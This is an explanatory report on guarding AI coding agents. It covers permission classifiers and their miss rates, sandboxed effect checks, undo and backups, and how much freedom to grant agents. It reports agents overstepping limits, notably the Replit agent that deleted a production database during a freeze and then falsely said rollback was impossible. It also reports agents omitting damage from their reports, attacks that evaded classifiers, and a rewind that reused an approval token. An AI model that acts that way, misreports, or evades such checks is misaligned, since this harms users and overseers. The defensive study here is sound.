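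Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions outside the permitted set. But 132 of those 143 actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for certain tickets without saying whose files. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the checker had no way to know that.

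The 81% is therefore closer to a measure of how often the checker accepts the agent's guess when the user has left something out, and should not be read as the share of obviously forbidden actions that auto mode allows. Accepting the guess is still a failure by Anthropic's own standard, under which anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised, and a careful colleague who found a second owner's files in the folder would have asked.

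To test how much the missing rules mattered, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent was allowed to affect. They then had the checkers judge the recorded actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With the scope stated |
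|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual, because a stricter classifier normally misses less but blocks more actions needlessly. The agents also did better with the extra sentence, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks. Qu and colleagues had likewise found that agents rarely crossed a boundary the user had written down.

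The table can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 forbidden actions, while Codex's proposed 84. Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. A real user, without an answer key, may forget the restriction that matters. The researchers did not test partial or mistaken statements of scope.

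Some errors remained even when the scope was stated. A checker may have the rule that the agent can cancel only Alex's jobs, but it can't tell whose job is being canceled if the command contains only a job number. In a separate comparison of several models using the same checking procedure, the models missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they had the rule but no tool outputs, and 4% when they also had the outputs, which showed who owned each job. Withholding tool outputs from the classifier, as Claude Code does to protect it from planted instructions, therefore makes violations like these harder to catch.

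Codex's reviewer, which rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, had a different weakness. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A company that wants its boundaries respected regardless of risk would need to state this as a rule.

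### Fixed rules and learned judgement

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so an engineer can test it before relying on it. If a company blocks a command in Claude Code, the command stays blocked in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts, regardless of what the user or the agent has said.

Telling the agent "don't push this yet" is less reliable than setting a fixed rule, which Anthropic recommends to anyone who needs a guarantee. The classifier treats the remark as a boundary but has to find it in the conversation each time. In a long session, Claude Code compresses earlier messages to save space, and the remark can disappear.

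That guarantee covers only what the rule describes. Rules of this kind match a command's wording, so they can miss a different command that has the same effect. Nobody can list every dangerous command in advance, and a command may be dangerous in one task and necessary in another. A permission enforced by the server does not depend on the wording, but it cannot take the task into account either.

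A classifier can take the request into account. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic says the classifier blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. A rule against granting that role would also have stopped an administrator's agent from granting it for a good reason.

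The same flexibility makes a classifier less predictable. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 forbidden actions three times, under the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Cursor, which makes the agent that PocketOS used, had the same problem when building its own reviewer. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe running each test case repeatedly to find those that the reviewer sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. Inconsistent results usually meant that the reviewer's instructions were unclear, so the engineers could fix some of these cases by clarifying the instructions.

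A more capable model does not necessarily help. When Yang and colleagues gave the checkers in Codex and Qwen Code stronger models, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 in Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but the model had refused all 197 requests for a reasoned check, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Needless blocks on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

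Giving the classifier better information about the agent's surroundings seems to help more. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks designing attacks that auto mode would fail to block. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Claude Code now also checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

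A company can use rules to block the few actions it never wants an agent to take, such as deleting a production database, and use a classifier for the many actions whose acceptability depends on the task. Trębacz and colleagues write that they do not expect systems like theirs to provide deterministic guarantees, so a company should not rely on a classifier alone to block an action that must never happen.

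### Judging a command by its effects

Sometimes a command's effect depends on the contents of another file, so a rule or classifier that checks only the command can't predict it. For example, programmers often use the command "make clean" to remove temporary files before rebuilding a program, but what it removes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. If the Makefile is badly written, the same command may delete the source code.

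Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, which helps if the file is readable and the reviewer interprets it correctly. Caper, a system presented in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), runs the command before deciding whether to keep the result.

Caper first saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent is working. It then runs the command in the container with the network disconnected, and records which files the command changes, which passwords or keys it reads and which connections it attempts. It condenses this record into a short report, typically under one kilobyte, which a separate model compares with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and shows the agent the command's output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

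In one test, the user asked an agent to update a database with "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested it. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command because data was disappearing without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed.

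Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, contains 682 development tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work causes harm. The second, which they built themselves, has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for also destroys a file. Each of these tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Check | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
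|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and judge model. Seeing the effects made a modest difference on SABER and a very large one on tasks designed to hide the harm, as expected. The researchers used an inexpensive agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, so the auto mode figures describe its method, not the product with Anthropic's own models. Each system attempted each task only once.

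A further experiment suggests that the judge blocks few safe commands because it has the effects observed from running them. It blocked 1.0% of the safe twins with observed effects, but 61.8% when it had the whole conversation and no report of effects. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with Caper, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The predictions left the effects uncertain, so the judge blocked harmless commands along with harmful ones.

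Running a command in the sandbox added little delay, about half a second if the judge approved the command and a second and a half if it did not. The judge took about three seconds with or without the report.

Caper's main weakness is that it can undo only what happens inside the container. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine can't unsend an email to a customer or recover a volume deleted at a cloud provider. Wu and colleagues therefore disconnect the network, but the judge then sees only that the command tried to contact another service, not what the service would have done. At PocketOS, Caper might have reported that the agent read a stored credential and tried to reach Railway. Those would have been good reasons to stop a routine task in staging, but the report could not have shown that the volume held the production database.

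For actions on outside services, the closest equivalent is a preview from the service or tool, such as the list of planned deletions that Terraform normally shows before it acts. Many services have no preview, and a request takes effect as soon as the server accepts it.

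## Recovering from a wrong action: records, backups and undo

Some wrong actions will get past every permission, limit and check. The company has to find out what the agent changed before it can decide what to restore. Asking the agent is the quickest way but a risky one, as a well-known case from July 2025 shows.

### The Replit case

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language descriptions. He ordered a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records on executives and about as many on companies.

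Tom's Hardware reported that the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked about it. But it also falsely told him that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that reversed database changes.

SaaStr calls the false statement deception. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. His explanation seems more likely, because models often produce plausible answers about features they have no information on. Either way, a customer who believes his data is gone may stop looking for it. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge the agent's statement.

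Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this unacceptable. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for development and production, which Lemkin had not realised. Within 72 hours Masad announced separate databases, with the agent restricted to the development one by default. He also announced better restore tools, agent access to the internal documentation, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

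### What a record must show

SaaStr also called for a log of everything the agent does. Such a log is useful only if it does not depend on the agent's own account, because in the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt, some models often omitted or denied the damage in their final messages. An engineer can use a good log to establish who authorised what, which calls the agent made and what each call changed.

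The authorisation record in Lemkin's case would contain the freeze and show that nobody lifted it before the deletion. Approvals must be specific to be useful here. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that ties each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time. With a record of such approvals, nobody can later read permission for one deletion as permission for another.

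For each call, the harness should save the exact command, target, credential and time. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used in each later step, but leaves out the model's explanations. Those links help staff trace an error that has spread. Suppose a stock figure was wrongly zero, so the online shop's agent emailed a customer that an order was cancelled. If the record connects the email to that figure, staff can find every other email that relied on it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, similarly argues that outside commitments must remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them.

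A list of calls does not show what each call changed. Alexey Grigorev's log could have contained the single line "terraform destroy", which does not name the database that disappeared. The effects have to come from the affected system, for example as the contents of a record before and after the change. Even then, a comparison can miss changes in data it does not cover. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) compared snapshots of a simulated shopping service in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* and at first saw no changes to any shopping cart, because their software had skipped the large tables where the carts were stored.

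The record of an agent's actions also has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. If a company keeps this log in its production database, a command that deletes customer data may delete the log too.

### Which actions can be undone

Once engineers know what changed, the repair depends on the kind of action. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides agents' actions into four classes. Read-only actions change nothing, so they need no undoing. Reversible actions, such as switching on a setting, have an exact opposite. Some other actions have no exact opposite, but the agent or a person can compensate for them, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email. The rest are irreversible because compensating for them is impossible or would cost too much.

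| Action | Usual class | What the repair depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Read-only | Nothing, unless the agent later discloses the contents |
| Editing a file | Reversible | A saved copy of the earlier version |
| Changing a database record | Reversible | A saved copy of the old value, and no later changes that rely on the new one |
| Making a payment | Compensable | A refund, which may involve fees, delay and the recipient's consent |
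| Sending an email | Compensable or irreversible | Whether a correction repairs the harm |

The same command can be reversible at one company and irreversible at another. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if a copy exists. Zhai and colleagues conclude that neither a better model nor a better plan can remove the consequences of an action already taken. A company's only option is to change the tools beforehand, for instance by adding a way to cancel an order or by moving the irreversible steps to the end of a task.

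Even a reversible action can be hard to undo if someone has since changed the same data. Suppose an agent wrongly raises a price from $10 to $12, and an employee then sets it to $15 for a good reason. An automatic undo that restores the $10 price would erase the employee's decision. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) therefore lists whether a tool call's effect commutes with others as one of the call's properties. Effects commute if their order makes no difference. Two additions to a stock count commute, but when a price is set twice, the second value replaces the first, so the order matters.

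When an agent has taken many steps, someone must also decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues recommend returning to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants. In 1,008 simulated runs in which a user changed the request midway, this produced results as good as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer finished steps. Choosing the point is harder after an error, because someone must first work out which step was wrong.

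### Soft deletes

A company can make many deletions reversible by using soft deletes, which hide the data at once but destroy it only after a waiting period. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how Railway, a cloud provider, does this for volumes.

When a user asks to delete a volume through the dashboard, Railway checks that the user is an administrator and requires a second login step if the user has set one up. It then marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If somebody cancels before then, Railway removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data on the physical machine and removes the remaining records.

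In the published code, Railway still deletes a volume immediately if the request does not ask for the delay or lacks either the user's identity or the reference of the change. PocketOS lost its volume through Railway's API, which did not apply the delay at the time. A safer default would be to wait whenever information is missing, since keeping an unwanted disk for two days costs little.

Users can also lose the protection of a soft delete in less obvious ways. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab shows, one kind of signal cancels the deletion, but any other new instruction ends the wait and destroys the data early. An agent with permission to send such an instruction could bypass the delay. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening also ends on Sunday evening, possibly before anyone notices the deletion. And the delay applies only to deleting the whole volume, so it never begins if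 an agent empties a table inside the database.

### Snapshots and separate backups

Restoring emptied tables or overwritten records requires a copy of the earlier data. A snapshot preserves a system's state at one moment, while some databases keep a continuous history from which they can rebuild their state at any moment it covers. According to Replit's current documentation, its production databases keep seven days of this history by default, and users can restore them to any second in that period.

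The separation that Replit introduced after Lemkin's case has also changed how its customers recover. The agent's checkpoints now restore the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but not the production database. A user who loses production data therefore cannot recover it with the rollback button and has to restore the production database separately.

Restoring a whole database also removes correct changes. If an agent deletes 500 customers at two o'clock and somebody notices at six, restoring the database to just before two brings back the customers but removes four hours of new orders. Replit lets users view the old data without changing the live database, so they can first find the missing records and perhaps put back only those. Checking first is worth the effort because, after a restore, users can go back to an even earlier point but can't return to a later one.

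A history is of no use if it expires before someone discovers the error, or if deleting the database also deletes the history. At DataTalks.Club, the automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Companies therefore need another copy that the agent's credential cannot delete, ideally in a different account. They also need to test the copy by restoring it to a test system, since a backup job can report success every night and still produce unusable files.

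### The Swedish television season

A failed backup became international news in October 2026. The Swedish channel TV4 had planned to premiere the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* on 22 November. On 14 October the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit, and that the agent had deleted it all. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it did not know of any AI involvement.

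TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later attributed the loss to human error and said that no AI agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026) observed in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this wording does not rule out AI having some part. Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that by 19 October the channel had denied the reports of a rogue agent. No public evidence shows that an agent deleted anything.

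TV4 has been much clearer about the recovery. Lindqvist said that the backup had not worked, so the producers have to re-edit the season from scratch, and the channel has moved the premiere to 2027. The re-edit is possible because the raw footage survives. The outcome would have been the same whether an agent, an editor or a broken disk had destroyed the files. The case also shows the value of keeping the original material apart from the finished product.

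### Why restoring an agent is harder than restoring a program

Many agent products let users return the agent itself to an earlier checkpoint. Engineers have long restored ordinary programs this way after a crash, but agents add new difficulties. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, even though none of those runs changed a shared or outside system.

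In production, an agent will often have sent messages, placed orders or made payments since the checkpoint. Restoring the checkpoint erases the agent's record of those actions but doesn't undo them, so the agent continues as if they had never happened. The following example is from *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500, and the harness saves a checkpoint before the payment.
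2. The agent creates a unique reference, which we can call A, and sends the payment request. The bank pays Bob and stores reference A.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint, so the agent's history now ends before the payment.
5. The agent requests the payment again, but creates a new reference, B.
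6. The bank finds no earlier payment with reference B, so it pays Bob another $500.

The bank's safeguard against duplicates works, and would have prevented the second payment if both requests had carried reference A. An ordinary program could also cause a double payment if it created a new reference after restarting. Programmers prevent this by saving the reference before the first attempt, which works because the restarted program will make the same request. They cannot count on an agent to repeat its request, since the model generates each one afresh and may change the reference, the wording or the order of the steps.

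Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without one did. The researchers had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the restored agent had no record of having paid. The experiment therefore shows how the fault happens but not how common it is. The researchers also surveyed 12 widely used agent products and frameworks and found none that guarantees an action will take effect exactly once.

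A restored checkpoint can also bring back a used approval. In another of their tests, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data by issuing a single-use token. The agent deletes the data, and a dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the token again and can use it to delete a different customer's data. The attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, and failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

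### How often recovery makes things worse

This kind of harm can happen without a crash. Agents often write short programs that make several changes, and such a program can fail halfway. Suppose it adds an item to a shopping cart, saves a delivery address and then fails to place the order. The agent sees an error, rewrites the program and runs it again, which may add the item a second time.

Trofimov and Novikov studied how agents recovered from failed programs in recorded runs on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They replayed 200 failed programs and confirmed that 145 had changed something before failing. They could determine the outcome in 143 of these. In 30, the agent's recovery did further harm, which remained when the run ended. After weighting the results to represent all the recorded failures, they estimated the rate of harmful recovery at 24.6%, with a 95% interval from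 15.6 to 34.4%.

Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an action. Four destroyed data unrelated to the task, for example by emptying a cart the user had filled earlier. The other six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A monitor that looked only for repeated calls would have found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm.

These numbers probably don't describe current agents well. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app, and only nine of the 200 sampled episodes used models from 2026. But the finding that agents can do damage during a clean-up fits what happened at DataTalks.Club. After a serious error, a company should probably take away the agent's permission to make changes until a person has checked the recovery plan.

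### Recognising a repeated request

To prevent the second payment to Bob, some part of the system has to recognise that references A and B belong to the same intended payment. The model seems a poor choice for this. In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov asked a model to give each operation an identifier and reuse it when repeating the operation. The agent did harm in six of 17 cases without the identifiers, in five when the software enforced them, and in seven when the software also blocked every change made without one. When the software reported a conflict over a repeated action, the model created a new identifier. They tested only one small model with one prompt, so a stronger model might do better.

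Software could instead compare the contents of requests and block a second payment with the same amount and recipient. In the recorded runs, this approach would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the software compared requests. But in 30 episodes it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in the cart after the shop rejected the first order. Similarly, a payment system would block a legitimate payment if a user owed Bob $500 twice.

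ACRFence, the system Zheng and colleagues propose, limits the comparison to requests that follow a restore. It logs irreversible actions outside the agent, so the log survives when the agent's history is rewound. After the crash, a second model would compare the new request with the logged one. Because the recipient and amount match and only the reference differs, ACRFence would return the bank's original reply without contacting the bank, and the agent could continue as if it had just made the payment. If the agent instead tried to pay Carol, ACRFence would block the request, show the earlier payment and require an explicit decision to start a new line of work.

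Zheng and colleagues had tested the problem but had not yet built this solution. The second model could misjudge a request, especially if an attacker designed the request to confuse it.

If the agent crashes after the bank has paid but before the log records the payment, the log does not show whether the payment happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), which reports experiments that deliberately caused such failures, recommends recording each intended action before sending it and then checking with the outside service what happened. When the researchers removed that check, the uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain. *Agent libOS* (2026) likewise never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a crash as evidence that an action did not happen.

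An experiment in *Nexus* shows that a company checking only the final output would miss the resulting duplicates. The researchers stopped an agent just after an outside service had completed the third of six stages, before the agent could record it. They did this 24 times, using four recovery methods, and every run eventually produced the correct output. But 24 runs of six stages need only 144 actions, and the service recorded 174, so 30 were repeats.

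Some services provide no way to check whether they have already carried out a request. The harness then has to either stop or risk repeating the request, and the company should decide in advance which it prefers for each kind of action. Sending a reminder twice is a nuisance, but transferring a month's salaries twice could leave the company unable to pay its bills.

### Holding actions back

Another approach is to delay the payment until the rest of the task is complete. In Cordon, changes to files go to a temporary copy of the workspace, and messages, payments and other outside actions wait in a queue. Cordon then checks the task as a whole. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the queued actions. Otherwise it discards both.

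With such a queue, Bob would not have received the first $500 before the crash. If the restored agent queued the payment again, both requests would still be waiting, and a rule or a person could cancel one of them. After a crash, Cordon resends an action only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a hidden violation. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. In one case, a clean-up command targeted only files it was allowed to delete, but the queue of pending changes showed that it would delete far too many. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon can detect, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would do in ordinary work. Their list of risk types does not include duplicate payments.

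A queue also prevents the agent from learning the result of an action until the action runs. In the example with Bob, the agent could not confirm the receipt before the payment had gone out. This may not matter for an email at the end of a task, but an agent that has to book a flight before choosing a hotel needs the airline's answer to continue.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, which is to let the agent act but prepare the undo in advance. It saves snapshots of the agent's files and running programs. Before the agent changes a remote database, Planarian saves the old values of the affected records, and afterwards it notes which records changed. The database performs the save, the change and the note as a unit, so no change can go through without its undo information. To roll back, Planarian reverses the database changes, starting with the latest, and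 then restores the local snapshot.

Planarian also notifies the agent of a rollback and lets it keep its memory of the failed attempt, whereas Replit's checkpoints roll back the agent's memory along with the files. Losing that memory does little harm if the rollback has removed every effect of the attempt, but it is dangerous if the rollback has left a payment or an email in place.

In tests on system and database administration, Planarian as a whole made tasks take 1 to 3% longer. But on remote services the prototype can undo only database commands, and it rejects any remote request it cannot undo, so it would have refused to pay Bob. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else is changing the same data. That is reasonable for an agent's private test database, but customers of a live shop place orders all the time, and restoring the old values could erase some of their changes.

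### What remains out of reach

Restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure of information. If an agent posts a password in a company chat, engineers can delete the message and change the password, which removes most of the danger. If it emails a list of patients to the wrong address, the hospital can ask the recipient to delete the list but cannot confirm that no copy exists. Cordon's queue can help before such a message is sent, but afterwards the system can only record what it sent and where.

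When an agent acts through another company's service, that company, not the agent's developer, decides whether the action can be undone. A supplier may accept the cancellation of 500 unwanted items, charge a fee or refuse because the lorry has already left. Research has also paid little attention to recovery. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory and described rollback as the rarest capability among them.

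Recovery takes time even when it restores all the data. Copying ten terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, not counting the time to check the result. PocketOS apparently recovered everything, but by then the rental firms had spent a day without their current bookings.

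## Deciding how much an agent may do alone

Safeguards take time and money, and some make an agent less useful, so a company has to decide which actions justify them. Deciding this for each type of action makes more sense than deciding it for each agent. The online shop's agent may read logs, enlarge a disk and delete a folder in a single task. Applying the same safeguards to all three would either slow down the log reading or leave the deletion unchecked.

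### What autonomy is worth

On average, it pays to let an agent take an action alone when

value of time saved > expected loss + cost of controls.

The time saved is what a person would otherwise have spent doing or supervising the work. The expected loss is the sum of each possible accident's cost multiplied by its probability. It should include only losses beyond those a person would have caused, since people make mistakes too.

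Suppose an engineer's time costs $120 an hour, and an agent saves five minutes, worth $10, each time it restarts a test server. One restart in 50 interrupts a colleague's test and costs $60, so the expected loss is $1.20 per restart. If logging and a cap on restarts add 10 cents, the company gains $8.70 each time.

Now suppose the agent migrates a customer database, which means moving the data into a new structure. Each migration saves four hours, or $480, and requires basic controls that cost $100. One migration in 20 has a minor fault that costs $1,000 to repair, and one in 1,000 destroys customers' data at a cost of $2 million. Minor faults therefore cost an average of $50 per migration and disasters $2,000, so the company loses an average of $1,670 each time it lets the agent work alone.

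Disasters account for about 98% of the expected loss, yet the company may not see one for years. It has a 61% chance of completing 500 migrations without a disaster (0.999^500). If it does, the agent would appear to have earned $330 per migration, or about $165,000 in total, and the company could not tell from its accounts that the true average was negative.

The company can check the agent's plan, reduce the cost of a disaster, or do both. Suppose an engineer can review the plan in half an hour and catch four out of five disasters, but none of the minor faults. That is optimistic, given how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused. Suppose also that a tested backup costs $150 per migration and turns the disaster into a $50,000 outage, except in the one case in 100 when it fails.

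| Arrangement | Time saved | Minor faults | Disasters | Controls | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $480 | −$50 | −$2,000 | −$100 | −$1,670 |
| With a check of the plan | $480 | −$50 | −$400 | −$160 | −$130 |
| With a tested backup | $480 | −$50 | −$70 | −$250 | +$110 |
| With both | $480 | −$50 | −$14 | −$310 | +$106 |

On these assumptions, the backup is worth far more than the check. Adding the check to the backup costs $4 more than it saves on average, but it reduces the chance of losing $2 million from one in 100,000 migrations to one in 500,000. The average is a good guide only for losses that a company can absorb repeatedly. A company that would go bankrupt from losing $2 million should still add the check, because it would not survive to collect the savings from skipping it on later migrations.

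The disaster rate is the least certain number in the calculation, since nobody has measured how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. A company can instead work out the rate at which it would break even. Without a backup or a check, the migrations pay only if fewer than about one in 6,000 ends in disaster ($330 / $2 million). The test-server restarts pay as long as fewer than about one in six goes wrong.

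### Four levels of freedom

Nobody can do this calculation before every tool call, so a company has to sort actions in advance. The table below sorts them by whether the company can undo the action, how much damage one error could do, and how soon somebody would notice it.

| Level | Can the company undo it? | Blast radius | When an error would show | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act freely | Yes, or there is nothing to undo | Test systems or the agent's own files | Soon, or it hardly matters | Reading a log, restarting a test server |
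| Act within limits | Yes, by a tested method | A small, capped part of production | Before the agent reaches the cap | Restarting one production server of ten |
| Act after a check | Partly, or at some cost | One customer or service | Perhaps after hours or days | Sending a refund, changing how invoices round prices |
| Propose only | No | Many customers or the whole company | Too late to prevent the loss | Deleting backups, migrating a database without a tested copy |

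An action belongs at the strictest level that any of its three ratings requires. For example, engineers can reverse a faulty change to invoice rounding in a minute, but they may not notice it until customers complain at the end of the month. Noticing an error quickly helps only if some of the harm can still be prevented or undone.

The same action can also change level. With a tested backup, the migration could move from "propose only" to "act after a check". If somebody later discovers that the backups have been failing, the migration should return to "propose only".

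### Comparison with the L3M harness

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon that automatically sorts tools into four tiers, rating each tool by its least reversible kind of effect. "Jail" tools only read. "Tame" tools make changes that the harness can undo. With "feral" tools, the harness can restore the agent's own state, but outsiders may already have seen the effect. "Wild" tools have irreversible effects.

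Regardless of this rating, a tool counts as tame if tokens limit in advance what all of its effects can reach, even when nobody can undo its actions. Sending code to a repository is therefore tame if a person approved that destination when setting up the agent's permissions. None of the main kinds of effect that Eisenach and colleagues list ends up feral. In practice, the harness either lets a call run or, by default, sends it to a second model for review.

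The four-level table is stricter than L3M about approved destinations. If code sent to a repository goes live automatically, an error could reach every customer, so the table would require a check on that action. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, in which an agent that can read a secret key could copy it into a file it is allowed to send. L3M also doesn't account for how soon an error would show.

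But L3M has the advantage of working out each tier from the tool's effects, and it won't start if a tool is labelled as more reversible than those effects allow. A table that people fill in depends on their judgement, and somebody may well mark an action as reversible because of an untested backup.

Eisenach and colleagues also measured how much the limits reduced the agent's ability to complete tasks, using 37 command-line tasks and three attempts at each. With only tools that need no review, the agent solved 27.0% of the tasks at least once. When it could also use a command line without review, it solved 41.7%, so the restricted agent solved about two thirds as many tasks. Claude Code, running the same model with its permission checks off, solved 59.5%. The researchers attribute the gap between Claude Code and their less restricted agent to their harness, which they had not yet tuned.

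In further runs, a second model reviewed every command-line call. The agent and reviewer agreed that about 90% of these calls were safe, and in about 6% of cases the agent chose a safer tool instead. They failed to agree on 2.4%, so a person would have had to decide only those calls. Success rates hardly changed, but the agent and reviewer together made about 85% more model calls. This kind of review seems practical, though the experiment did not test whether it prevented any harm.

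Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, uses a simpler scheme with three tiers for its agent that handles internal IT requests. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a law firm's summary of Singapore's official guidance, describes how Dayos rates each request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could feasibly oversee it. The agent resets passwords alone, subject to a biweekly audit. It needs approval for fixes of moderate severity and cannot change anyone's permissions.

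Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible. That is true if the agent resets the wrong account and locks somebody out for an hour. However, if the agent gives an impostor a new password, the company can change the password again but cannot take back what the impostor has read. A reversibility rating therefore depends on which errors the raters thought of.

### Earning more permission

A company can begin with a strict level and relax it as evidence accumulates. Trials in staging come first, because mistakes there do little harm. These trials show whether the agent can do the job at all, but staging rarely contains the odd records and forgotten connections of a live system. Six national cyber security agencies also warn, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), that an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test.

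The next step is a shadow run, in which the agent receives real requests and live data but only proposes actions. An engineer does the work as usual, and the company compares the agent's proposals with what the engineer did. Suppose the agent proposes 400 server restarts in a month and the engineer made 380 of them. The other 20 deserve the most attention, since the agent may have been wrong or may have noticed something the engineer missed. The agent's credential should be read-only during the run, so that the agent cannot act on a proposal by mistake.

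Shadow runs are better at testing single decisions than long tasks. The agent never sees the result of the first step it proposes, so it has to guess that result when proposing later steps. Only a limited release, in which the agent acts on a small part of the system, can test how it responds to the results of its actions.

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, released coding agents in this way. According to Rajah & Tann, it first gave them only to its own employees, for use on low-risk systems, and did not let them connect to external tools. It used this phase to build central logging, test its safeguards against attacks, and reduce the burden on the people approving the agents' actions.

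After release, a team can use an error budget to decide when to tighten the rules again. The idea comes from site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running. A service that aims to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers can keep releasing changes until those minutes are used up, and then they stop risky releases and work on reliability.

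A company could similarly tolerate five wrong restarts per 1,000. If the agent exceeds that limit, it would need approval for each restart until engineers have fixed the cause. This works for errors that are frequent but do little harm. No number of destroyed customer databases is acceptable, so a single near miss in a migration should be enough to withdraw the agent's permission to run migrations alone.

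The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that people tend to over-trust automated systems that have performed reliably. An agent with a good record may therefore gain more freedom just as its supervisors begin to pay less attention.

### How many clean runs are enough

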